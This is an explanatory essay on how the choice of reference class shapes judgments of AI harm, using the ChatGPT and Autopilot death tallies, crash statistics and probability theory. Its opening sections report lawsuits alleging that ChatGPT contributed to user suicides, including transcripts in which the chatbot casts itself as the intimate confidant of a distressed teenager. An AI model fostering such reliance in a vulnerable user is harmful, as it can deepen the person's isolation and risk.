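# Choosing Reference Classes When Judging How Dangerous an AI Harm Is

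## What is a reference class, and how can it change the verdict on an AI harm?

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to judge the risk of a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver looks at the claims of other young drivers, and a surgeon quoting the odds of an operation looks at earlier patients. The choice is harder for artificial intelligence because the systems are new and each resembles several older things. A chatbot that talked with someone in the weeks before a suicide is in some ways like a search engine, a defective product, a drug with side effects and a bad counsellor. People expect very different amounts of harm from those four, so the choice of comparison can largely determine the verdict.

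A public quarrel in January 2026 centred on comparisons of this sort. On 20 January Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, shared a post on X that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths, five of them alleged suicides. He wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied within hours. NDTV (2026) reported that he called the cases "tragic and complicated" and pointed out that almost a billion people use the product, some of them perhaps in a fragile state. He then said of Tesla's driver-assistance system, "apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot."

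Neither man was neutral. Musk's xAI sells a rival chatbot, Grok, and he was suing OpenAI and its backer Microsoft for up to $134 billion. People often pick the comparison that suits them, knowingly or not, but the three numbers would need the same scrutiny even if people with no stake in the dispute had produced them.

### Nine deaths, a billion users, fifty deaths

The post that Musk shared gave no source for its figures, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths*. The same totals appear in a late 2025 article by the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré, *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, though the post may not have drawn on it. Five of the nine deaths she counts are suicides over which families had sued OpenAI. The rest come from press reports and include a man with bipolar disorder who died in what she describes as suicide by cop, after a breakdown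 centred on ChatGPT, and a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. The mother is counted because of her son's use of the chatbot, which makes "deaths per user" awkward to calculate.

A death can be "linked" to a chatbot in such a tally without proof that the chatbot caused it. When Fortune (2025) reported seven of the lawsuits, covering four of the suicides, no court had yet tested the allegations. The facts of a single case can also support both sides. In transcripts that the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, gave to PolitiFact, the chatbot presents itself as the friend who has seen his darkest thoughts and is still listening. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be true, and neither establishes whether he would have lived without the chatbot. The tally may also be too low, because it includes a death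 only if somebody finds the conversations and a lawyer or reporter takes up the case. More suits followed during 2026.

Dividing nine deaths by Altman's rough figure of "almost a billion" users gives about one death per hundred million users, which looks negligible. But the deaths came to light mostly through American courts and newspapers over about three years, while the user count is worldwide and at its latest size. That count also treats a person who asked once for a recipe the same as a person who talked to the chatbot every night for months. OpenAI estimates, in figures that Harrison Dupré quotes, that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If they are the relevant group, the denominator is more than 600 times smaller than the one for all users.

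In any population of nearly a billion, many people die by suicide every year, whatever software they use. The count of nine linked deaths therefore doesn't measure how many users died by suicide or how many died because of ChatGPT, and no choice of denominator can fix that.

The Autopilot figure also depends on which crashes are counted. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver is supposed to supervise throughout. Altman's number is in line with public tallies of reported deaths, which go back to 2016 and include crashes outside the United States. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used a narrower set. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Of these, 29 were fatal.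 Investigators excluded 15 of the 29: four because the evidence was indeterminate, four because another vehicle was at fault, and seven because the crash was unrelated or Autopilot was not fully engaged. That left 14, about half the original count. When it closed the case, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

Nobody has publicly vetted the nine ChatGPT deaths in a comparable way, so comparing nine with "more than 50" mixes two standards of evidence. Autopilot had also been on the road for seven years when ChatGPT appeared. A driver's exposure to danger is measured in miles, and Altman gave no mileage. Users also contribute to the harm in different ways. A typical Autopilot crash involves a driver who stopped watching the road, while the lawsuits against OpenAI concern people who were confiding in ChatGPT. Finally, Autopilot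 replaces unaided driving, while ChatGPT may replace anything from a call to a crisis line to talking to no one. Nobody can tell from these numbers which product is more dangerous.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provides a count with even less context. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026) reported that he said "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" in a deposition made public in February 2026. Suppose that were true, and suppose, for illustration, that Grok had a twentieth of ChatGPT's users and the same underlying rate of linked suicides. If ChatGPT had five such deaths, we would expect 0.25 for Grok, and Grok would have none nearly four times in five by chance alone. A count of zero from a small product is therefore weak evidence that the product is safer.

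### From counts to rates

The first step in correcting a bare count of harms is to divide it by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. Exposure is usually measured in miles for cars, and might be measured in users, conversations or hours for chatbots. Dividing harms by exposure within a reference class gives the base rate, or how often the harm occurs in that class. A benchmark is a measured rate of harm, usually from human performance, with which one compares the AI system's rate.

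The main information missing from crash data on driver assistance is exposure, such as miles driven. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which such a system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not the system caused it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts are not adjusted for miles or any other measure of exposure, so a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars covering more distance. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also report more than one that relies on customer complaints. Manufacturers have the mileage figures, as NHTSA noted when it first released the data, but the order does not require them to provide them.

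Even Tesla's own records are incomplete. The company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The regulator concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged was uncertain. This problem is fixable. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage data from several manufacturers to control for exposure when estimating how well driver-assistance features work, and its results agreed with earlier studies. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked NHTSA to make standardised mileage reporting compulsory, drawing on its own forthcoming comparison of highly automated vehicles with human drivers.

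A rate still depends on the reference class used to calculate it. One crash in NHTSA's file happened in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, when a Tesla Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. That trip belongs to the class of American car trips, but also to the classes of trips on rural highways with cross traffic and trips on Autopilot. Each class has a different rate of fatal crashes, and we can't tell from probability theory alone which one to use.

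Someone taking the outside view would have estimated the danger of that drive beforehand from the record of similar drives. The inside view is an estimate based on the details of the case, such as how well the software detects a trailer crossing the road, how closely the driver is watching, and how long the trailer will be in sight. The outside view guards against a persuasive story about why this case is special, but it is less reliable when the old cases differ from the new one, as they can when a technology changes every few months.

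NHTSA relied heavily on the details of individual crashes when it judged Autopilot. It declined to rely on a simple comparison of crash rates from report counts, and examined the seconds before impact. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, which would have given an attentive driver time to react. The agency concluded from this pattern that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and called the problem a safety defect. That finding did not depend on whether more people die per mile with Autopilot than with unaided driving.

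### Four jobs for a comparison

Much of the confusion in arguments like Musk's and Altman's comes from using one comparison for several purposes. A comparison can serve at least four purposes, and the cases it draws on must meet different requirements for each.

One purpose of a reference class is to forecast how often harm will occur. The class has to resemble the new case in whatever produces the harm. Its base rate multiplied by the expected exposure gives the expected number of harms. For example, a forecast of next year's Autopilot deaths should use earlier miles driven by similar drivers with similar software. The forecast does not depend on whether those deaths would be acceptable.

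A comparison can also show whether an AI system is worse than what it replaces. This requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the system, including any harm from whatever it displaced. For Autopilot, the baseline is the same drivers making the same journeys unaided. For ChatGPT, it is what its distressed users would have done instead, and neither Musk nor Altman offered any information about this. People often use a human benchmark in place of this baseline, but it is a poor substitute when the system takes on work that no human was doing or leads people to do more of something risky.

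A comparison can also help judge whether a risk is tolerable, by borrowing a level of risk that a society or regulator has accepted elsewhere. Harrison Dupré's article compares ChatGPT with "Charged Lemonade", a heavily caffeinated drink sold by the American restaurant chain Panera. Lawsuits and press reports linked the drink to at least two deaths, and Panera decided in May 2024 to take it off its menus. ChatGPT stayed on the market after being linked to nine deaths. The comparison is an appeal to consistency, on the reasoning that if two deaths were enough to withdraw the drink, nine should be enough to withdraw ChatGPT. It would be absurd as a forecast, since caffeine and conversation harm people in quite different ways.

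That is a fair question, but the answer depends on how many lemonades Panera sold, how many people use ChatGPT, and what each group would lose if the product disappeared. It is also easy to choose a different standard. American roads killed more than 42,000 people in 2022, and no government proposes to withdraw cars. Almost any chatbot death toll can look small by the standard applied to cars and scandalous by the one applied to Panera's lemonade.

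The last purpose of a reference class is to decide which rules should apply. Treating an AI system as a known kind of thing brings in the rules and the burden of proof that go with that kind. Autopilot is part of a car, so its maker must report crashes, and a regulator with engineers and legal powers can investigate. Tesla filed a recall covering every model with Autopilot in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA. The ChatGPT deaths came to light instead through reporters and families who sued, and a family that sues for negligence has to prove its case.

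A reference class can be good for forecasting harm but wrong for judging whether an AI system leaves people better off. Suppose, in an invented example, that a health service lets an AI system answer its night-time medicines line. The system takes a million calls a year, and 20 callers come to serious harm after bad advice. Similar systems abroad have harmed between 18 and 22 callers per million, so anyone who used them as the reference class would have forecast the result almost exactly. But a manager who defends the system as "no worse than others of its kind" is misusing that class, because the foreign record doesn't show whether callers are better off with the system.

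Before the change, nurses answered the line and harmed 10 callers per million calls. The AI system harms 20, so it is twice as dangerous by that benchmark. But the nurses could take only 400,000 of the million calls each year, and callers who got no answer came to harm at a rate of 50 per million. The old arrangement therefore led to 34 harms a year, 4 among answered calls and 30 among unanswered ones. The AI system prevents 14 harms a year relative to this counterfactual baseline. If the health service could instead have hired enough nurses to take every call, the baseline would be 10 harms a year, and the AI system would cause 10 more than that.

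If the same health service withdraws any medicine that seriously harms more than 5 patients in a million, applying that tolerability standard to the AI system would mean withdrawing it too, although returning to the old arrangement would raise the number of people harmed from 20 to 34. None of these rates determines whether the law should treat the system as a medical device, whose maker must show in advance that it is safe, or as an information service, which an injured caller has to take to court.

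## Why does probability theory not pick the class for us?

Forecasting harm from the invented medicines line was easy because there was only one reference class, the similar systems abroad. Most real cases belong to several classes with different records. Logicians call the argument from a class to a case the statistical syllogism. If a proportion p of class A has property B, and this case is a member of A, then the probability that this case has B is p. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, the chance that he has fleas is 5 percent. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more or less common in each of those groups.

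If all dogs are mammals and Flint is a dog, then Flint is a mammal, whatever else we learn about him. In a statistical syllogism, however, a second true premise can support a different answer. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated this with an imaginary John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three figures can be true together, yet each gives Smith a different chance of surviving the year.

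P(B | A) is the probability of B given membership of A. The axioms of probability constrain how these probabilities relate to each other. For instance, the survival rate for all men of thirty must be a weighted average of the rates for those with cancer and those without. But the axioms don't determine which A to use for Smith. If we defined A by everything we know about him, he would be its only member, and we would have no past cases from which to estimate his chance of survival.

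Venn thought the problem was mild when one class lies inside another. He advised narrowing the class as long as the gain in similarity outweighs the loss of cases. The problem is worse when classes merely overlap. Suppose nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. These figures don't settle whether an Englishman with consumption should go, because nearly all such people might recover there, or nearly all might die, and both figures would still be true. Most of us would judge by his illness rather than his nationality, but, as Venn noted, that requires knowledge beyond the two figures.

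### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The best-known rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency. In 1949 he recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled." Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that the rule's two requirements conflict, because narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable.

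A narrower class contains fewer cases, so it gives a less precise estimate. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a surveillance video on which 18 of 20 cars run a red light. The estimated chance that another car does the same is 90 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval spans about 70 to 97 percent. With 1,800 of 2,000 cars, the interval shrinks to about 89 to 91 percent. Precision grows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many. Broadening the class can therefore make the estimate more precise, but the added cases may differ slightly from the one we are judging. Reichenbach's rule does not specify how much imprecision to accept for a closer match.

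Reichenbach held that probabilities apply literally only to long sequences of events, and that practical needs often settle which sequence to use for a single case. This works for an insurer, who cares about averages. Venn pointed out that an insurance office could price policies for consumptive Englishmen from its table for Englishmen or its table for consumptives and balance its books either way, until customers saw both tables and applied under the cheaper one. A customer has only one life, so he can't rely on an average.

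The rule also gives no answer when neither class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three spectators are Canadian, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if we class him as a spectator, 10 percent as a former Boy Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian.

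In this version, we can settle the matter from the counts. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them is both a scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. If twenty people had paid, this deduction would fail and the conflict would return. We can solve Alfred's case only because the totals give us some information about how the classes overlap, which we usually lack.

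Reichenbach's advice for such cases was to make no estimate. Thorn thinks we can sometimes do better. Suppose 60 percent of small dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live to twelve. A dachshund is both, and if we know nothing else relevant about it, Thorn finds it reasonable to put its chance of living to twelve between 40 and 60 percent. That may be a sensible belief, but it doesn't limit the true rate for dachshunds, which could be 10 percent or 90 percent, as in the Madeira example.

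Taken literally, the rule even permits absurd classes. The set of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve is narrower than the set of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. The set containing only Flint is narrower still, and its rate is either zero or one. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed letting a narrow class override a broad one only if its statistics conflict with the broad figure, not if they are merely vaguer. If 25 percent of Californians have degrees, and all we know about southern Californians is that the figure lies between 10 and 40 percent, we may keep using 25 percent. This condition stops the class of one from overriding broader classes, because a rate known only to lie between zero and one conflicts with no other figure. Thorn argues that the condition still allows some bad inferences, and excluding artificial classes requires a separate account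 of which statistics are relevant.

### Classes that cannot usefully be divided

Salmon instead proposed using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one where no further division would change the rate. A feature C is relevant to outcome B within class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). We should divide the class by every relevant feature and by no others, since a needless division throws away data. To estimate whether a man will live ten more years, we look at his age, health and occupation and ignore his car's number plate. For the Tesla that hit a trailer near Warrenton, cross traffic and the driver's attention are probably relevant, and seat colour is not.

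This explains why some narrow classes are better than others, which Reichenbach's rule did not. But Salmon admitted that it could still leave two answers. He imagined an endless series of draws from an urn in which red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones. Each class could be homogeneous. The second draw belongs to both, and because two is the only even prime, there are no other draws in the overlap to show which proportion to use.

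Homogeneity is also hard to define. We can always divide a class by the outcome itself, which gives one group with a rate of one and another with a rate of zero, so a definition has to forbid some divisions. Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, showed how hard it is to specify which ones, using the example of a town newspaper that reports each fatal accident the day after it happens. We could sort days by whether the previous day's paper came out two days before an issue reporting a death. That feature belongs to an event before the accident and predicts accidents almost perfectly, but nobody can use it until the accident has happened.

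Even with a good definition, we could never confirm that a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert note that this would mean checking every possible division, which nobody can do with finite data. In practice, we stop dividing when we know of no more relevant features, or when measuring them is impractical. Salmon called the class "epistemically" homogeneous in the first case and "practically" homogeneous in the second. In both cases, the choice of class reflects what we happen to know and can feasibly find out.

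### Other meanings of probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rivals to defining probability as frequency run into versions of the same problem. Subjective Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, and anyone can have a degree of belief about John Smith without naming a class. But if any consistent set of beliefs will do, it is unclear why those beliefs should guide a doctor or a regulator. If beliefs have to fit known frequencies, the Bayesian must decide which frequencies to use, which again means choosing a reference class.

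On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it varies with the evidence we include. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so we have to specify the set-up. It could be a car on a highway, or this car, with this software and this driver, approaching this trailer. Salmon noted that his arguments about reference classes also apply to propensities, with only a change of wording.

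Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic. Smith has one chance of survival given his age and another given his cancer, and these don't conflict because he has no unconditional chance of survival. The mathematics seems sound, but Hájek concedes that the practical question remains open, since Smith's insurer still has to act on one of the numbers. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that doctors can't avoid the problem by treating probabilities as degrees of belief, because they would still need to know which facts about other patients should constrain those beliefs.

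### When dividing a class reverses the verdict

The choice of class can change which of two options looks safer, as well as how large a risk looks. In Simpson's paradox, a difference that holds within every subgroup reverses when we combine the subgroups. The figures below are invented.

| Road | Driver assistance on | Unaided driving |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 45 crashes in 90 million miles (0.5 per million) | 4 crashes in 10 million miles (0.4 per million) |
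| City streets | 25 crashes in 10 million miles (2.5 per million) | 180 crashes in 90 million miles (2.0 per million) |
| All roads | 70 crashes in 100 million miles (0.7 per million) | 184 crashes in 100 million miles (1.84 per million) |

Assisted cars crash 25 percent more often than unaided cars both on highways and on city streets, yet 62 percent less often overall. The reversal happens because drivers use the system mostly on highways, where all cars crash less often. If the assisted cars had kept their crash rates on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the unaided cars, they would have had 230 crashes instead of 70, compared with 184 for the unaided cars.

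Here we should trust the rows for each kind of road, because the road affects both whether drivers switch the system on and how likely they are to crash. But dividing further is not always an improvement. Suppose the system makes drivers stop watching the road, which is close to what NHTSA concluded about Autopilot. If we compared attentive and distracted drivers only with others like them, the system might look harmless, because we would have removed the way it causes crashes. Attention is a relevant feature in Salmon's sense, and someone forecasting a particular trip should use it, but someone asking whether the system makes driving more dangerous should not hold it fixed. The tables for road type and for attention could contain identical numbers, so we can choose the right comparison only if we know what causes what.

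### Using a narrow class and a broad one together

We do not always have to choose between a narrow class and a broad one. Statisticians often combine them by partial pooling, which gives the narrow class more weight as its data accumulate:

estimate = w × (narrow rate) + (1 − w) × (broad rate), where w = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and m is the weight given to the broad class, measured in cases. The value of m depends on how much rates differ among similar narrow classes. In a common version for yes-or-no outcomes, m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1, where p is the average rate across those classes and s is the standard deviation of their true rates. If the classes have similar rates, s is small, m is large, and the broad class gets a lot of weight.

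Suppose AI systems that give medical advice cause some minor harm in 2 percent of consultations on average, and the rate varies between systems with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then m is 195. A new system has harmed 3 of its first 50 patients, or 6 percent. Its own record gets a weight of 50/245, about 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 2.8 percent. If it had harmed 60 of 1,000 patients, also 6 percent, its record would get a weight of 0.84 and the estimate would be 5.3 percent.

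If the rates of existing systems varied by three percentage points instead of one, m would fall to about 21, and the same 3 harms in 50 would give an estimate of 4.8 percent. The method therefore handles Reichenbach's trade-off in a principled way, but only after somebody has decided which systems belong to the family. It also assumes that the new system is a typical member of that family, as if drawn at random. If the new system is of a different kind, pooling pulls its estimate towards an irrelevant number.

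### Which class should a court use?

Courts have to settle such disputes with whatever data the two sides bring. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill at least doubled her risk. Cheng gives no numbers, but suppose both sides agree that her risk after the spill was 4 in 10,000. If her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and their risk is 1 in 10,000, the spill quadrupled her risk. If the company compares her with smokers who take hormone supplements, and their risk is 3 in 10,000, the spill raised her risk by only a third. Both classes are reasonable, so a jury's common sense won't help much in choosing between them.

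Cheng proposes treating the choice of class as model selection, which means deciding how complicated a model the data can support. A class that is too narrow picks up random noise and predicts new cases badly, like a curve that bends to pass through every point, while a class that is too broad misses real differences between cases. Statisticians have criteria for balancing these two errors, and a court could use one to compare the classes that the parties propose.

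One such criterion, Akaike's, gives each model a score of 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. Suppose there are 40 cases with 8 harms. A single class has a rate of 20 percent and a score of 42.0. Dividing the cases by some feature into two classes of 20, with 3 harms in one and 5 in the other, gives rates of 15 and 25 percent and a score of 43.4, so the single class has the better score. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, the single class scores 402.3 and the divided model scores 398.0, so the narrower classes now have the better score.

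Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but notes that a court only has to decide which side's class is better. This improves on leaving the choice to intuition, though the better of two self-serving proposals may still be poor. Franklin adds that Akaike's criterion is only one of several respectable options. He prefers the simpler approach of finding which features correlate with the outcome and using the class of cases that share all of them. He says the problem is unsolved when that class is too small or empty. For example, if 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and we have no data on Texan philosophers, no selection criterion can supply the missing rate.

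### Many predictions and a single case

Software now makes predictions about thousands of people at a time, and Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that these large numbers make the reference class problem easier to deal with. They don't think machine learning escapes the problem, though, because two equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same individuals.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need readmission. Both have the right average for every group the hospital has checked, but they often disagree about individuals. The hospital can form a new reference class from the patients for whom the first model's prediction is clearly higher. Say the first model predicts 30 percent for this group on average, the second predicts 10 percent, and 12 percent of the patients are actually readmitted. The first model's average is 18 percentage points too high,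 so subtracting 18 points from each of its predictions for the group lowers its average squared error. The hospital then repeats the process with the next large disagreement.

Each repair reduces the error by at least a certain amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models give similar predictions for almost everyone. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate that, for two reasonably accurate models, about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would bring the predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients. An organisation with that much data has no good reason to pick arbitrarily between two models that conflict on a large scale.

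The result does not apply to a single patient. She may be among the 5 percent for whom the models still give different figures. Even if they give the same figure for her, the hospital can check it only against groups. She will either return or not, and both outcomes are possible whether her risk is 12 percent or 30 percent. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data removes the problem for individuals.

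Rare harms raise another problem, because the tolerance has to be smaller than the risks at issue. With a tolerance of five percentage points, two models count as agreeing even if one puts the risk of a death at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred. By the same formula, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the data needed by about 3,000 if the models start with the same error. The method also needs records from the same population as the people it will be applied to.

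### A new technology with little data

A new AI system is a hard case for all of these methods. Its own record is the narrowest and most relevant class, but at first it is almost empty. The older classes have plenty of cases, but we can't yet tell which of their features matter for the new system, because we need data to learn that too. Franklin advises exposing prior beliefs about relevance to scrutiny by a committee of experts or by cross-examination, since no formula can check them.

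Suppose a new medical chatbot has handled 200 consultations without serious harm. That record alone is compatible with a true rate of serious harm as high as about 1.5 percent. One analyst pools the chatbot with nurse-staffed advice lines, which seriously harm 1 caller in 10,000, and another pools it with experimental treatments, which seriously harm 1 patient in 100. If each analyst gives the chosen class the weight of 1,000 cases, the first estimates 0.8 harms per 10,000 consultations and the second estimates 83. The estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred, so the chatbot's record has not narrowed the gap between the two classes.

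After 200,000 consultations and 40 serious harms, the same two analysts would estimate 2.0 and 2.5 per 10,000, and their original disagreement would hardly matter. So for common harms, the choice of class matters most early on, when people are deciding whether to release a system and how closely to watch it. For rare harms it matters for much longer, and some people deny that a catastrophe that has never happened has any class to start from. The record also has to stay relevant as it grows. If the company replaces the underlying model after six months, the 200,000 consultations become one more older class, and the analysts have to decide how much weight to give them.

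## What makes a comparison class appropriate?

Those analysts can at least check a proposed class for particular faults. Which faults matter depends on which of the four purposes the comparison serves.

### Forecasting harm

To check whether harm comes about in the same way in the old cases and the new one, it helps to break the path to harm into steps. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. Multiplying the three gives a forecast:

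expected harms = patients exposed × P(malfunction) × P(harm | malfunction)

Each factor in a forecast can come from a different reference class. Suppose AI software will set the dose on drug pumps for 500,000 patients. Similar software has malfunctioned for 1 patient in 10,000, and wrong doses from older pumps harmed 1 in 5 of the patients who received them. The forecast is 500,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or 10 patients harmed. The older pumps are a reasonable class for the harm rate, because a wrong dose has the same effect on the body whatever caused it, but they would be a poor class for the malfunction rate, because worn valves and software errors have little in common. Even the harm rate needs checking, because nurses who caught the older pumps' wild errors might miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

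The exposure also has to be of the same kind. A rate of harm per conversation from a chatbot that answers short factual questions won't apply to a chatbot that people talk to for hours.

Analysts can test whether a class is stable by splitting it by date. If a system harmed 30 people in 100,000 uses in its first year and 10 in 100,000 in its second, the pooled rate of 20 per 100,000 describes neither year. If better software explains the fall, the second year alone is the better guide.

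The class must also contain enough recorded cases. As a rough rule, when n cases have produced no harm, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a harm is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million harmless cases. This assumes that somebody would have recorded any harm that occurred. If half of all harms go unreported, collecting more cases in the same way won't correct the estimate.

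Few classes pass all four tests. The mechanism deserves the most weight, because analysts can partly correct for failures on the other three by adjusting for exposure, dropping old years and pooling sparse data.

### What people would do otherwise

A comparison class meant to show what would happen without an AI should contain the alternatives people would actually use. Imagine an app that identifies wild mushrooms and poisons 10 people per million mushrooms identified through its mistakes. Field guides poison 20 per million and expert foragers poison 1. The app's maker could truthfully advertise it as twice as safe as a field guide. Suppose, though, that without the app people would have checked 30 percent of those mushrooms in a field guide, taken 10 percent to an expert, and left the other 60 percent in the ground. The baseline is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 1, or 6.1 poisonings per million,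 so the app has raised poisonings by nearly two thirds.

Researchers can estimate what people would have done without the app by looking at what users did before it existed, what they do when it is offline, or what people did in places that didn't have it yet. When researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers, they also have to match the roads and the kinds of crash.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a threshold for acceptable risk. They write mainly about military and other safety-critical systems, and argue that AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. This is a good objection to calling a system acceptable merely because it errs no more often than people do. But whoever decides whether to replace a human operator still needs to know how much harm the operator's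 mistakes cause.

### Chosen and imposed risks

Causal mechanisms matter much less for judging whether a risk is tolerable. Skiing and nuclear power harm people in ways that have nothing to do with software, yet either could provide a relevant standard for an AI risk. The comparison is appropriate if people's reasons for accepting the familiar risk also apply to the AI risk. That depends on who bears the risk, whether they chose it, who benefits, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether one failure can hurt many people at once.

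In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial, error and correction, so he could infer what the public accepts from accident records. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefit in dollars, with one curve for voluntary activities such as skiing and another for involuntary ones. Based on the gap between the curves, he suggested that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities. He also suggested that accepted risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit.

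Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Without it, the best fit to the other three points had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for the voluntary data. The two curves therefore cross, and the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant. On these fits, doubling the benefit would shrink that ratio by a factor of about 18.

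The estimates of benefit were also fragile. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. Under a third-power law, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in accepted risk, as large as the whole gap between Starr's curves. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the ability to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it. They also noted that Starr had hedged his results more carefully than many who cited them. It is therefore believable that people accept greater risks when they choose them, but a user's agreement to an AI product's terms does not justify multiplying the tolerable risk by 1,000.

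It is often unclear who has chosen a risk. Starr counted driving as involuntary, presumably because many people cannot get to work without it. The Connecticut mother in the tally of nine deaths linked to ChatGPT did not choose the risk that killed her, so a standard for voluntary risks such as skiing would not fit her case, even if it fitted her son's.

Starr's assumption about trial and error is also limited because a society can learn by correcting its mistakes only if it can recover from them. An agency can later pay a benefit that its software wrongly refused, and a carmaker can recall a car, but a developer cannot recall an AI model that strangers have already copied. A history of tolerating correctable errors is therefore weak support for tolerating one that can't be undone.

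### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. The 76 participants, from an American civic group called the League of Women Voters, judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Some scored the benefits and others the risks, giving 10 to the lowest item and scoring the rest in proportion. All of them then judged whether each risk was too high. About half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, and only 40 percent were that its risk was acceptable. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people accept the risks they live with.

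The participants also rated each activity on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and whether people could control it. Two factors largely accounted for the ratings. "Dread" covered risks that seem catastrophic, probably fatal and instinctively frightening. "Unknown" risk covered hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect or poorly understood.

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how three groups of lay people and a group of experts rated the risk of 30 activities. They found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the activities. The experts' risk scores followed those estimates closely, but the lay scores followed them only moderately. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest activity, while the experts thought it much safer. The researchers could predict these two groups' average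 scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and the groups' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' scores were not related to dread, lethality, or any of the other seven characteristics rated in the study.

Much of the disagreement over nuclear power concerned its worst case. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official reactor study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a year. These figures may not be directly comparable, because "prompt" deaths exclude later cancers, which respondents may have included.

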